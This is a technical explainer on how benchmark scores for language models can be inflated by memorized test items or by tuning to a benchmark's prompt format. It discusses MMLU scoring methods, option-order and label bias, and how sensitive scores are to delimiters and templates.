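# Surface-format sensitivity as a sign of benchmark tuning, as distinct from memorized test items

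## Test questions, their presentation, and two ways a score can be inflated

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it answers correctly. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such test, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Researchers and companies use benchmark scores to compare models, assuming that a model that does well on the test would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.

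That assumption can fail in two ways. The training data may have contained the test questions, so the model reproduces memorized answers, or the developers may have fitted the model to the benchmark's layout without training it on the questions. Both inflate the score, and we can't tell which happened from the score alone. Changing either the questions or the layout while keeping the other fixed helps, but only if we can distinguish a question from its layout.

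An *item* is one test question with its correct answer and any answer options. Its *surface format* is everything about its presentation that can change without changing the question or the correct answer.

### The parts of a multiple-choice prompt

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Whoever runs a benchmark therefore has to turn each item into a prompt. Here is an invented item about the atmosphere, set out roughly as MMLU would have it, with one solved question in front:

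```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about earth science.

Question: Which instrument measures air pressure?
 A. thermometer
 B. hygrometer
 C. barometer
 D. anemometer
Answer: C

Question: Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?
 A. oxygen
 B. nitrogen
 C. carbon dioxide
 D. argon
Answer:
```

The first line is the instruction, worded as Hendrycks and colleagues give it in their text. The sample prompt in the same paper omits "(with answers)" and puts the options on one line as (A), (B), (C), (D), so MMLU had two presentations from the start.

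The solved question is a few-shot example, included to show the model what the task is. MMLU comes with five fixed examples per subject, and a prompt with no examples is called "zero-shot". *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, prescribes five hand-picked examples per benchmark, with the correct answers spread across the letters to avoid a skew such as four As and one B. The blank line between questions is the delimiter.

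Evaluators also differ in smaller details of the prompt. Some write "Q:" for "Question:". Some label the options "A.", others "(A)", and others wrap the letter in tags. Gu and colleagues put a space before each letter because most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, encode a letter at the start of a line differently from the same letter after a space. With the space, the "B" in the list and the "B" after "Answer:" are the same token. The remaining elements of the prompt are the order of the options and the closing cue, "Answer:".

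An evaluator can delete the atmosphere question's instruction, number its options or move nitrogen to the bottom of the list, and the correct answer is still nitrogen, although in the last case the correct letter becomes D. A benchmark's *native format* is the presentation in which its creators publish it and evaluators normally run it. In practice, several formats may fit this definition. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs for running MMLU: the original code, the version in EleutherAI's Harness and the one in Stanford's HELM.

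Some changes are not clearly just changes of presentation. Reordering the options is harmless for the item above, but it can invalidate an item whose last option is "All of the above" or whose third is "Both A and B". Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ran into this problem and went through three MMLU subjects by hand, rewriting questions so that their answers no longer depended on the order. Swapping one solved few-shot example for another is a change of presentation, but Alzahrani and colleagues also include a condition in which the example is the test question itself with its answer, which gives the answer away.

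Paraphrase is harder to classify, but it is safer to count it as a change to the item's wording and keep it separate from surface format. "Which gas is the main component of air?" has the same correct answer as the question about the atmosphere, but it may be easier, and a model that has stored the original word for word may fail to connect the two. Replacing a wrong option (argon with helium, for example) changes the item itself, because the wrong options help determine how hard the question is.

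### Three ways to read off an answer

The prompt does not settle how to get an answer out of the model's probabilities. Alzahrani and colleagues distinguish three methods.

*Symbol scoring* uses the prompt as printed above and compares the probabilities of the labels A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable label counts as the model's answer. Hendrycks and colleagues scored MMLU this way.

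In *cloze scoring*, the prompt contains the question and the cue but not the options. The evaluator then measures how probable each option's text is as a continuation.

*Hybrid scoring* keeps all the options in the prompt but compares the probabilities of their texts. Alzahrani and colleagues use the same prompt for hybrid scoring as for symbol scoring, including the letters. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) lists the options without letters. The training templates in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) already included this layout.

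The names vary from paper to paper. Gu and colleagues call the symbol method the "multiple-choice formulation", while *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) calls it "label scoring" and calls the cloze method "string scoring".

The methods can disagree about the same model and the same item. The probabilities in this table are made up:

| Option | Symbol: probability of the label | Cloze: probability of the text, other options hidden | Hybrid: probability of the text, all options shown |
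|---|---|---|---|
| A. oxygen | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| B. nitrogen | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| C. carbon dioxide | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| D. argon | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Answer counted | argon | oxygen | nitrogen |

Suppose this imaginary model favours the letter D whatever option it labels. This is *selection bias*, a tendency to choose certain positions or labels regardless of their content. Symbol scoring works only if the model connects each letter with the option beside it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) calls this ability symbol binding. A model that lacks it can get the item wrong even if it has learned the relevant facts about nitrogen.

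The cloze column fails for a different reason. Its four numbers add up to only 0.24 because most of the probability goes to continuations that are not on the list, including correct ones such as "N2", "mostly nitrogen" and "nitrogen gas". *Surface Form Competition* (2021) gives this problem its name: several correct wordings share the probability, but only one is an option. Hybrid scoring shows the options, which shifts probability towards the listed wordings.

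Cloze scoring has the compensating advantage of ruling out some format changes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options cannot matter when the prompt contains none of them, and the same is true of their labels. However, Gu and colleagues note that cloze scoring cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above", which means nothing without the others.

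Cloze scoring also leaves the evaluator with a further decision. The logarithm of an option's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, and every additional token lowers it, so long options start at a disadvantage. One remedy is to divide by the number of characters:

score = ln P(text | question) / number of characters

With the cloze probabilities in the table, this gives −0.35 for oxygen, −0.30 for nitrogen, −0.28 for carbon dioxide and −0.92 for argon. Carbon dioxide wins, largely because it is long. Another remedy corrects for the fact that some words are common whatever the question:

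score = ln P(text | question) − ln P(text)

For the second term, Gu and colleagues use the probability of each option's text after "Answer:" with no question before it. Suppose those probabilities are 0.004 for oxygen, 0.001 for nitrogen, 0.0008 for carbon dioxide and 0.0005 for argon. Adding the question then multiplies the probability of oxygen by 30, nitrogen by 90, carbon dioxide by 25 and argon by 20, so this rule selects nitrogen. Each of the four options has now ranked first under some rule in regular use, although the model's knowledge of the atmosphere has not changed.

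### Storing an item and using it

Researchers call it *contamination* when test material turns up in training data, though *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the field has no unified definition. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, lists among its forms the test item word for word, a paraphrase of it, the document its writer took it from, and later discussion of the benchmark. These differ in how much of the benchmark's format they preserve. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching very large text collections, comes with a classification that separates leaked entries in the benchmark's exact format from entries where the question appears but the answer is in ordinary prose. For example, a training text might contain the nitrogen item complete with its option letters, or only the question followed by a sentence about nitrogen.

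Contamination is a fact about the data. Whether it raises the score is a separate matter, and Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, designed an experiment to keep the two apart. They trained BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in masked words, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled examples from a classification task, such as short sentences with a number for their sentiment. They split the task's test set at random and put only one half, the "seen" half, into this text. Afterwards they trained the model further on the task itself, a step known as fine-tuning. They then defined two quantities:

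- mem = accuracy at filling in the masked label on seen items, minus the same on unseen items, before fine-tuning
- expl = accuracy at the task on seen items, minus the same on unseen items, after fine-tuning

Because the split is random, neither half should be harder than the other, so a difference between them points to exposure. The first quantity measures memorization, or whether the model can retrieve the label. The second measures exploitation, or whether earlier exposure helps the model answer test questions. Magar and Schwartz stress that memorization does not guarantee exploitation, since a model may memorize an item and still answer it no better than one it has never seen.

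The second quantity, which Magar and Schwartz call exploitation, is the one that matters for interpreting benchmark scores. *Item memorization* here means exploitation, a score gain that occurs because the model saw particular test items, or close copies, in training. If the model has stored an item but does not use it, the score does not change. Finding a benchmark in a training corpus therefore does not by itself show that any model's score is inflated.

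### Format tuning and ordinary sensitivity

*Format tuning* is a score gain that comes from training a model on a benchmark's style of presentation, or from selecting a model that suits it, and it does not require exposure to the test items. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) describes the broader mechanism, in which even a model that has not memorized the answers can learn statistical regularities from example problems and score higher without reasoning any better. Thousands of other questions with four lettered options and an "Answer:" cue could teach a model how to respond to the format of the atmosphere item. Such learning is one result of training on the test task, the wider practice of using knowledge of an evaluation during training. Selection can have the same effect without any such questions. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best MMLU score,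 that version is likely to be one that happens to suit MMLU's prompt.

Whether such a gain counts as inflation depends on what the score is meant to measure. Gu and colleagues treat answering lettered questions as a skill that models acquire during training, and they consider the lettered format the more representative test for models that have that skill. On that view, a model that learns to match letters to options no longer loses marks on questions it could otherwise answer. The gain is more plausibly inflation when it is limited to one benchmark's layout and disappears when a label or delimiter changes, because people don't use the score to judge how well a model handles a particular layout.

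*General format sensitivity* is the change in score across presentations that any model may show, whether or not it was tuned. A model's probabilities depend on the text of the prompt, so any change to the prompt can shift them. When two options have nearly equal probabilities, as argon and nitrogen might on another item, a small shift can change which one ranks first.

Distinguishing benchmark tuning from memorized test items requires two comparisons. The first tests the same items in a different layout. The *format drop* is accuracy in the native format minus accuracy in the altered format. The second tests different items in the original layout, which requires a replica set.

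A *replica set* is a newly written test set meant to match an existing benchmark in content, difficulty and style. For example, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) presents GSM1k, a replica of the arithmetic benchmark GSM8k. The *replica gap* is accuracy on the original minus accuracy on the replica. Since the new questions are supposed to be equally hard and cannot have been in the training data, people usually interpret a positive gap as overfitting, meaning a gain on the old test that does not reflect a gain in the ability it is meant to measure.

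Now take a model that scores 70% on a benchmark and would score 60% without the help of whichever effect is at work. In the simplest case one would expect the following:

| What lies behind the extra points | Old questions, new format | New questions, old format |
|---|---|---|
| Item memorization | stays near 70% | falls to about 60% |
| Format tuning | falls to about 60% | stays near 70% |
| General format sensitivity | moves up or down, as it does for other models | stays near 70% |

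The first row assumes that the model has stored the content of the answer. If it has stored the letter B instead, moving nitrogen to another position makes the stored answer wrong, so item memorization also produces a format drop. In the second row, the replica gap can be close to zero while the score is still inflated, because a good replica copies the style of the original and a model tuned to that style keeps its advantage.

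For a single model, the last two rows can look the same. A fall from 70% to 60% in a new layout could come from tuning or from the variation any model shows when its prompt changes. Telling them apart requires a *reference model*, meaning one of similar ability whose training, as far as anyone knows, included neither the benchmark nor its format. If the reference model also loses ten points in the new layout, the first model's drop is not evidence of tuning.

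## Reordering and relabelling the answer options

Moving nitrogen from B to D in the atmosphere item changes both the letter in front of it and its place in the list, and a model may favour particular letters or particular places. *Label bias* is a tendency to choose certain letters whatever they stand for, and *position bias* is a tendency to choose certain places in the list, such as the first or the last. In the native format B is always second, so the two biases are hard to tell apart, and together they make up selection bias. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, draw this distinction (they call label bias "token bias") and propose a simple account of how such a preference affects the answer:

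probability of a letter ∝ preference for the letter × support for the option beside it

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The preference term covers position as well, because letter and place go together. Suppose a model leans towards D and has learned enough about the atmosphere to favour nitrogen, but not by much. With invented numbers, swapping oxygen and argon has this effect:

| Option | Support for the option | Original order: letter, its preference, product | Oxygen and argon swapped |
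|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 0.30 | A, 0.20, 0.060 | D, 0.40, 0.120 |
| nitrogen | 0.45 | B, 0.15, 0.068 | B, 0.15, 0.068 |
| carbon dioxide | 0.15 | C, 0.25, 0.038 | C, 0.25, 0.038 |
| argon | 0.10 | D, 0.40, 0.040 | A, 0.20, 0.020 |

The model picks nitrogen in the original order and oxygen after the swap, although nitrogen has not moved. If nitrogen had moved to D instead, its product would have been 0.18 and the model would have answered correctly by a wide margin. Reordering can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. It matters most when the model is unsure. If support for nitrogen were 0.95, no ordering of the four options would change the answer.

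### Measuring the bias and counting changed answers

Counting how often a model answers A is a poor measure of selection bias, since the benchmark may simply have many correct answers at A. Zheng and colleagues use recall instead. The recall of a letter is the share of questions the model gets right among those whose correct answer has that letter. *Recall standard deviation* (RStd) is the standard deviation of the recalls, which for four options is

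RStd = √{ [ (r_A − r̄)² + (r_B − r̄)² + (r_C − r̄)² + (r_D − r̄)² ] / 4 }

where r̄ is the mean of the four. A value of zero means that the model does equally well wherever the correct answer stands.

The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes between any of the orders tested, where choices are compared by the option's text, not its letter. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, compute it over rotations, which shift every option by one place and move the option at one end to the other. With four options, four rotations give each option each letter once.

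Accuracy can stay the same when the options are reordered, even if many answers change. For example, suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, with 25 correct answers at each letter. A model has learned the answers to 60 of them, 15 at each letter, and picks A on the other 40. Ten of those 40 have their correct answer at A, so the model scores 70%. If every option then moves down one place, with the last going to the top, a different ten of the 40 have their correct answer at A, and the score is still 70%. The model still picks A on all 40, but A is now a different option, so ten answers go from right to wrong, ten from wrong to right, and twenty from one wrong option to another.

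A second imaginary model has also learned 60 answers but picks a letter at random for the rest. Over the same two orders, the two models compare as follows:

| When the model has not learned the answer | Accuracy in each order | RStd | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always says A | 70% | 17.3 points | 40% |
| It picks a letter at random | about 70% | about 0 | about 30% |

The flip rate depends on how many orders are tested. Over four rotations, the random guesser would flip on nearly all 40 questions, because it has only a 1 in 64 chance of picking the same option every time on a given question.

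When an evaluator moves every correct answer to one letter, the first model scores 100% if that letter is A and 60% if it is B, C or D. The four scores average 70%, the same as its score in the native order. So selection bias on its own mostly changes which questions a model gets right, and it changes the total only when the correct answers are unevenly spread over the letters.

### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

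Zheng and colleagues tested llama-30B, a 2023 model from Meta, on MMLU with every correct answer moved to the same position. Its accuracy was 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D, compared with 53.1% in the native order. According to Alzahrani and colleagues' summary of *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) found orderings that shifted GPT-4's results on some MMLU subjects by up to 30% in either direction.

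Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the fixed-position test in 2024 on 11 openly available models, with no few-shot examples. Five of them give an idea of the range (accuracy on all of MMLU, in per cent):

| Model | Native order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 | 39.1 |
| Llama2-70b-chat | 61.1 | 41.8 | 62.2 | 75.1 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
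| Mistral-7b | 59.6 | 52.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 60.4 | 59.4 |
| Yi-34b | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 73.3 |
| Yi-6b | 61.1 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 63.1 | 62.2 |

When every correct answer was at D, Llama2-7b scored below the 25% expected from blind guessing. The favoured letter differs even within the Llama2 family, where Llama2-7b did best at A and the 70-billion-parameter chat model did best at C. But the means in the last column are all within three points of the native score, as expected from the imaginary example.

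It is less clear how much of this comes from the options' letters and how much from their positions. Zheng and colleagues tested this on gpt-3.5-turbo. When they scrambled the letters, so that B might label the last option, RStd on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, RStd fell to 1.0. They concluded that label bias is the main cause and that position bias varies irregularly from model to model. Alzahrani and colleagues ran a version of the scrambling test on their 11 models and judged it inconclusive. RStd rose by 15.2 points for Llama2-7b but fell by 9.0 for Llama2-70b-chat. The distinction matters little when interpreting a score drop, because an ordinary reshuffle changes both the letter and the position of an option.

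Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, tested ten models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and two shuffled versions of it, with five few-shot examples. For each question in a shuffled version, they drew one of the 24 possible orders of the answer options and left the letters A to D in place. They measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly in both the original and a shuffled version, averaged over the two shuffles. All ten models scored lower on this metric than on the original MMLU, with relative drops ranging from 6.2% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct (80.3 to 75.3) to 27.2% for Falcon-40B-Instruct (54.7 to 39.8).

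These drops look worse than they are. A question counts only if the model gets it right twice, so the metric can never exceed the original accuracy, and it penalizes any model that guesses. Suppose a model has learned the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

right in both versions = k + (1 − k)/16

For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an accuracy of 80.3% gives k = 73.7%, and the second line predicts 75.4%. Gupta and colleagues measured 75.3%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the prediction and the measurement are both 58.0%. The fit is worst for Falcon, with 43.4% predicted and 39.8% measured. Across the ten models, guessing accounts for roughly three quarters or more of the drop in accuracy, so most of the drop needs no explanation in terms of tuning or memorization. The same arithmetic holds for a model that picks A whenever it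 has not learned the answer, since a random shuffle puts the correct option at A a quarter of the time.

Part of the remainder may come from the questions. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of MMLU questions list their options in a logical order, such as numbers from smallest to largest. Guidance on writing tests for people recommends this, because a random order can make a question needlessly hard for weaker students. Shuffling also damages options such as "all of the above", which Hanna and Feng found in 78 of 1,140 sampled MMLU questions.

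### Memorized letters

Memorizing an item can also cause accuracy to drop when the answer options are reordered, if the model has stored the correct option's letter, "B", and not its text, "nitrogen". So although order is a matter of presentation, not every such drop is evidence of format tuning rather than memorization.

The imaginary test of 100 questions shows how one might tell letter memory from selection bias. This time the model has learned 60 answers, has memorized the correct letter for 8 more questions (two at each letter), and answers A on the remaining 32. In the native order it scores 60 + 8 + 8 = 76. In each of the other three rotations the memorized letters are all wrong, so it scores 60 + 0 + 8 = 68. With selection bias alone, all four orders gave 70. Because letter memory raises only the native score, one can look for it by comparing that score with the average over several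 other orders. The spread among those other orders shows how much variation to expect by chance.

Even a clear advantage for the native order would not establish tuning or memorization. The same advantage would appear if the options had a logical order, if they included phrases like "all of the above", or if the correct answers happened to favour the letter the model chooses most often. The wrong answers after a shuffle help a little, because a model that has memorized the correct letters should keep choosing them, whatever options they now label. But a model that always answers A will do the same on questions where A was originally correct, so the pattern is informative only for letters the model does not already favour.

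One can also move each option together with its letter, so that nitrogen is still B but comes last in the list. A memorized "B" is then still correct. When Alzahrani and colleagues did this across MMLU in their version of the scrambling test, all 11 models lost accuracy, from 1.3 points for Llama2-13b-chat to 9.7 for Llama2-7b. Memorized letters cannot explain those losses. The models seem to cope less well with lists in an unusual order, such as C, A, D, B.

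### Was Yi-6b fitted to the style of MMLU?

Alzahrani and colleagues found that Yi-6b, a small model from the Chinese company 01.AI, ranked third of 11 models on MMLU but fell to seventh or eighth when they replaced the answer letters with rare symbols or switched to cloze scoring. Mistral-7b and Llama2-7b, which are similar in size, never moved more than two places. The researchers write that Yi-6b's drop could indicate overfitting to aspects of the benchmark's style, but they could not check because the training data are not public.

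Their shuffling experiment seems at first to support the idea. It used the three subjects they had edited by hand: college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts. Yi-6b fell 8.3 points, from 41.3% to 33.0%, while Mistral-7b gained 1.0 points.

However, the three subjects contain only about 300 questions, so Yi-6b's loss comes to 25 questions. If a third of its answers changed between right and wrong, chance alone would typically produce a net change of about ten questions either way. A loss two and a half times that size would be fairly persuasive for a model picked out in advance. But Yi-6b had the largest fall of 11 models, and by chance at least one of 11 would fall that far about one time in fifteen. The same shuffle also raised Llama2-13b-chat's score by 6.0 points, a gain that tuning to MMLU's order would not explain.

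The full benchmark, with 14,042 questions, is a better test, and on it Yi-6b looks unremarkable or even robust. Its mean over the four fixed positions is 62.2%, against 61.1% in the native order, and it is the only one of the 11 models whose mean is higher than its native score. It also has the smallest gap between its best and worst position, 5.9 points, compared with 43.0 for Llama2-7b. If eight points of Yi-6b's score had come from memorized letters, its mean should have been about six points below its native score, since a memorized letter is right in only one of the four positions. When options moved together with their letters, Yi-6b lost 3.4 points, and six of the other ten models lost more. The eight-point fall on three subjects is therefore weak evidence about Yi-6b.

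The losses under new labels are larger and do cover all of MMLU. Alzahrani and colleagues tried two sets of symbols in place of A, B, C and D. One consisted of common characters ($, &, #, @) and the other of rarer ones (œ, §, a Cyrillic letter and ü). The changes in accuracy, in points, were:

| Model | Accuracy with A–D | Change with common symbols | Change with rare symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 54.5 | −22.6 | −24.6 |
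| Yi-6b | 61.1 | −14.3 | −13.5 |
| Llama2-7b | 41.8 | −15.6 | −12.1 |
| Mistral-7b | 59.6 | −16.9 | −6.9 |
| Yi-34b | 73.4 | −6.8 | −6.4 |

This table refutes the argument from rankings. Llama2-7b kept its rank because it was already last, yet it lost nearly as many points as Yi-6b with the rare symbols and more with the common ones. Yi-6b started third, only a hundredth of a point ahead of Llama2-70b-chat, with Mistral-7b close behind.

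Mistral-7b is the more useful reference model, since its native score is within two points of Yi-6b's. With rare symbols, Yi-6b lost 6.6 points more than Mistral-7b, as expected if Yi-6b had been tuned to the letters. With common symbols, Yi-6b lost 2.6 points less than Mistral-7b. A model whose score depended on the letters A, B, C and D should lose the extra points whichever symbols replace them, so the two results together don't support tuning. It seems more likely that each model has trouble with particular symbols.

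RStd also rose with rare symbols, from 3.6 to 26.1 for Yi-6b and from 4.0 to 39.1 for phi-2, so their accuracy came to depend heavily on which symbol stood beside the correct answer. This looks like a failure to match symbols to options (symbol binding). A model may have practised that skill only on the letters A to D, but most multiple-choice tests use those letters, so a drop in accuracy under œ and § would show familiarity with lettered questions in general rather than with MMLU in particular. Milder label changes lowered accuracy far less, at least for gpt-3.5-turbo, the one model on which Zheng and colleagues tried them. Its accuracy was 67.2% with A to D, 67.0% with lower-case letters, 66.5% with letters in brackets and 65.8% with numbers.

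Cloze scoring removes the labels but also changes how the evaluator reads the answer, so either change could have contributed to the drop in scores. Yi-6b was not the worst affected there either, losing 18.7 points while Yi-34b lost 24.1. The experiments don't settle whether 01.AI trained Yi-6b on questions in MMLU's style, but they give no good reason to single it out.

### Results on newer models

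The 2024 experiments mostly judged sensitivity by changes in accuracy and rank. Hanna and Feng measured accuracy, flip rate and RStd side by side and found that they do not move together. They tested four small models on 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. Asking for nothing but the letter gave these results on MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate over all rotations | RStd |
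|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is almost equally accurate whichever position the correct answer is in, but it changes its choice on more than a fifth of the questions when the options are rotated. It is more like the hypothetical model that guesses at random than the one that always picks A. An evaluator who looked only at RStd would conclude that it is insensitive to order.

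The measures diverged further when Hanna and Feng changed how the models answer. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to reason briefly before answering, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points and its RStd fell from 5.6 to 0.8, but its flip rate stayed about the same (54.7% and 53.3%). With GPT-4.1 mini they also tried a two-stage method in which the model first answers without seeing the options and then matches its answer to one of them. This cut the flip rate from 20.3% to 12.6% and left accuracy practically unchanged, at 81.6%. A model can therefore become much less sensitive to option order with almost no change in its score, so a high flip rate does not mean that the score is inflated.

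Hanna and Feng also show that RStd can mislead when it is calculated from a single option order. They had the models rate each option separately from 0 to 100, with no letters and no list, so position could play no part. GPT-4.1 mini still had an RStd of 3.2, more than in the ordinary test, because the correct answers at each letter belong to different questions. Of the 41 questions in the sample whose correct answer was an option like "all of the above", 37 had it at D, and such an option makes no sense when rated alone. Without these questions, accuracy at D rose from 77.4% to 82.6%, close to the other letters. Hanna and Feng avoid the problem in their main results by pooling all rotations, so that every question counts once at every letter. Most RStd values from 2023 and 2024 lack this correction, but the rises to 26 and 39 under rare symbols are too large for it to matter much.

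Some flips may have nothing to do with order, because hosted models do not always return the same answer to the same prompt. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, ran most of its multiple-choice tests once in the original order and twice with shuffled options. Scores varied even for frontier models, and more for smaller ones. To check whether this was just sampling noise, it also repeated the runs for three frontier models on a small test, M-ARC, without changing the order. For xAI's Grok 4, reordering moved the score more than repetition did, so the effect was not just noise.

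Harder questions and longer lists of options make flips more common. Several 2026 studies examine *decision models*, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. In *Maya a1* (2026), one such model flipped on 36.4% of questions in languages where its accuracy was close to chance and on 19.7% of questions in English. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested five decision models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options, and shuffling the options changed 31% to 55% of their answers. The same paper lengthened the list from 2 options to 20 for Gemma 4 12B, a general model from Google, and the share of questions on which its top answer had a probability below 0.9 rose from 7% to 29%. Comparing flip rates across benchmarks is therefore risky, because a higher rate may only mean that a benchmark is harder for the model or has more options.

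Comparing two models with the options in the same order removes any order effect they share, but not the effect of one model being more sensitive to order than the other. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) looks at visual tests on which a larger model does worse than a smaller one, and reorders the options for both. In one case, reversing the order cut the smaller model's lead from 30 to 9 on the paper's measure, because the larger model improved. The smaller model stayed ahead in all six cases checked. A single order can therefore misstate the size of a gap even when it correctly shows which model does better, so an argument about tuning that relies on the size of the gap needs several orders.

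*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) compared original and shuffled category orders explicitly to test for memorization. The models classified satellite images into 62 categories and everyday photos into 100, with the categories either in the datasets' original order or in one of three random orders. For six openly available models, the original order made no consistent difference. The gap ranged from −0.9 to +1.3 points across 24 comparisons and averaged +0.05. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did better with the original order in all four comparisons, by 1.1 to 1.5 points.

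That small advantage could mean that GPT-6 Luna saw the original lists in training, but it could also come from the model's very strong position bias. In a separate quiz with four options, it chose the first one 97% of the time. Every question in these image datasets has the same list of categories, so a preference for the top of the list always favours the same few categories in the original order and different ones after each shuffle. If the favoured categories are common or easy to recognize, the model will score higher with the original order even without memorization. Wongso and colleagues say that their tests cannot distinguish the two explanations.

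Their results also suggest that training can reduce order sensitivity. The two general-purpose models in the study, which chose by letter, gave the same answer in all three random orders on 55% to 57% of the images. Four decision models, which other developers had built by further training general-purpose models, did so on 66% to 80%. The decision models also produce their answers differently, so training may not explain the whole difference. But if practice at choosing from lists makes a model less sensitive to order, a model tuned on thousands of multiple-choice questions may lose less accuracy than an untuned one when the options are reordered, and passing a shuffle test would not rule out format tuning.

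## Changing delimiters, prompt templates and few-shot examples

An evaluator can also leave the answer options as they are and change the text around them, such as the punctuation, the instruction or the solved examples. These changes don't affect which letter is correct, so memorized letters cannot explain a drop in the score.

### How many formats there are

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes a format as a combination of small choices. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) follows this scheme with six choices: the capitalization of words like "Question", the mark after those words, the spacing between parts of the prompt, the spacing between an option's label and its text, the type of label, and the bracket or full stop around the label. The atmosphere question might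 begin "Question: Which gas" with options A) to D), or "QUESTION- Which gas" with options 1. to 4. Each choice has between 4 and 16 settings, which gives at least 4⁶ = 4,096 formats.

Running a benchmark in every format would take too much computation, so Sclar and colleagues wrote a search program, FormatSpread. It samples plausible formats, tries them on small batches of questions, and does more of its testing on the formats that seem likely to be the best or the worst. The *spread* is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. For LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model from Meta, it reached 76 points. They also found that a format's effect on one model only weakly predicted its effect on another, so a benchmark with a single fixed format will favour some models by luck.

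The gap between a model's best and worst scores grows with the number of formats the evaluator tries. If the model's scores in different formats follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap will average 5.6 points with two formats, 15.4 with ten and 20.4 with thirty. A figure like 76 points comes from searching for extremes over many tasks, and an evaluator who switches from one ordinary format to another should expect a much smaller change.

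### One character between the examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character that separates one few-shot example from the next. They tried the newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols, and kept the questions, the examples and the rest of the prompt the same. With "&" as the delimiter, the join between the two questions in the atmosphere prompt would look roughly like this:

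```
D. anemometer
Answer:C&Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?
A. oxygen
```

They tested models that had been through further training to follow instructions, and put the examples and the question into a single user message, as someone using a chatbot might. Accuracy on MMLU, in per cent, was as follows:

| Model | Best delimiter | Worst delimiter | Mean of all 30 | Newline | Spread |
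|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (newline) | 33.7 (&) | 39.8 | 52.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (!) | 40.1 ($) | 49.7 | 52.5 | 25.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 43.4 | 54.0 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 73.7 | 80.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) | 69.3 | 67.1 | 45.6 |

Su and colleagues describe the variation as ±23%, but the figure is the gap between the worst and best scores, not 23 points in each direction. Their summary also understates Qwen2.5-7B's spread as 23.5 because it omits the model's lowest score, 40.1% with "$".

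They also claim that an evaluator can put any model in the lead by choosing the delimiter, but among the three small models this holds only if the delimiter can differ between models. When all three get the same delimiter, Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma-2-9B with the other five, so Llama-3.1-8B never leads. To put it first, the evaluator has to give it a newline and give the other two models worse delimiters. This could happen in practice, since people often compare scores that different teams obtained with different prompts, but a leaderboard with one fixed prompt would not allow it.

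One or two delimiters often account for most of the spread in a model's scores. GPT-4o scored between 61.0% and 78.6% with 28 of the delimiters, and below 61.0% only with ":" and "?". On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Gemma-2-9B scored 65.0% with "?" and between 79.0% and 81.4% with every other delimiter. The question mark was also the worst delimiter for both Llama models on that test. Perhaps the question mark in "Answer:C?" makes the answer look doubtful, in which case it is not a neutral separator.

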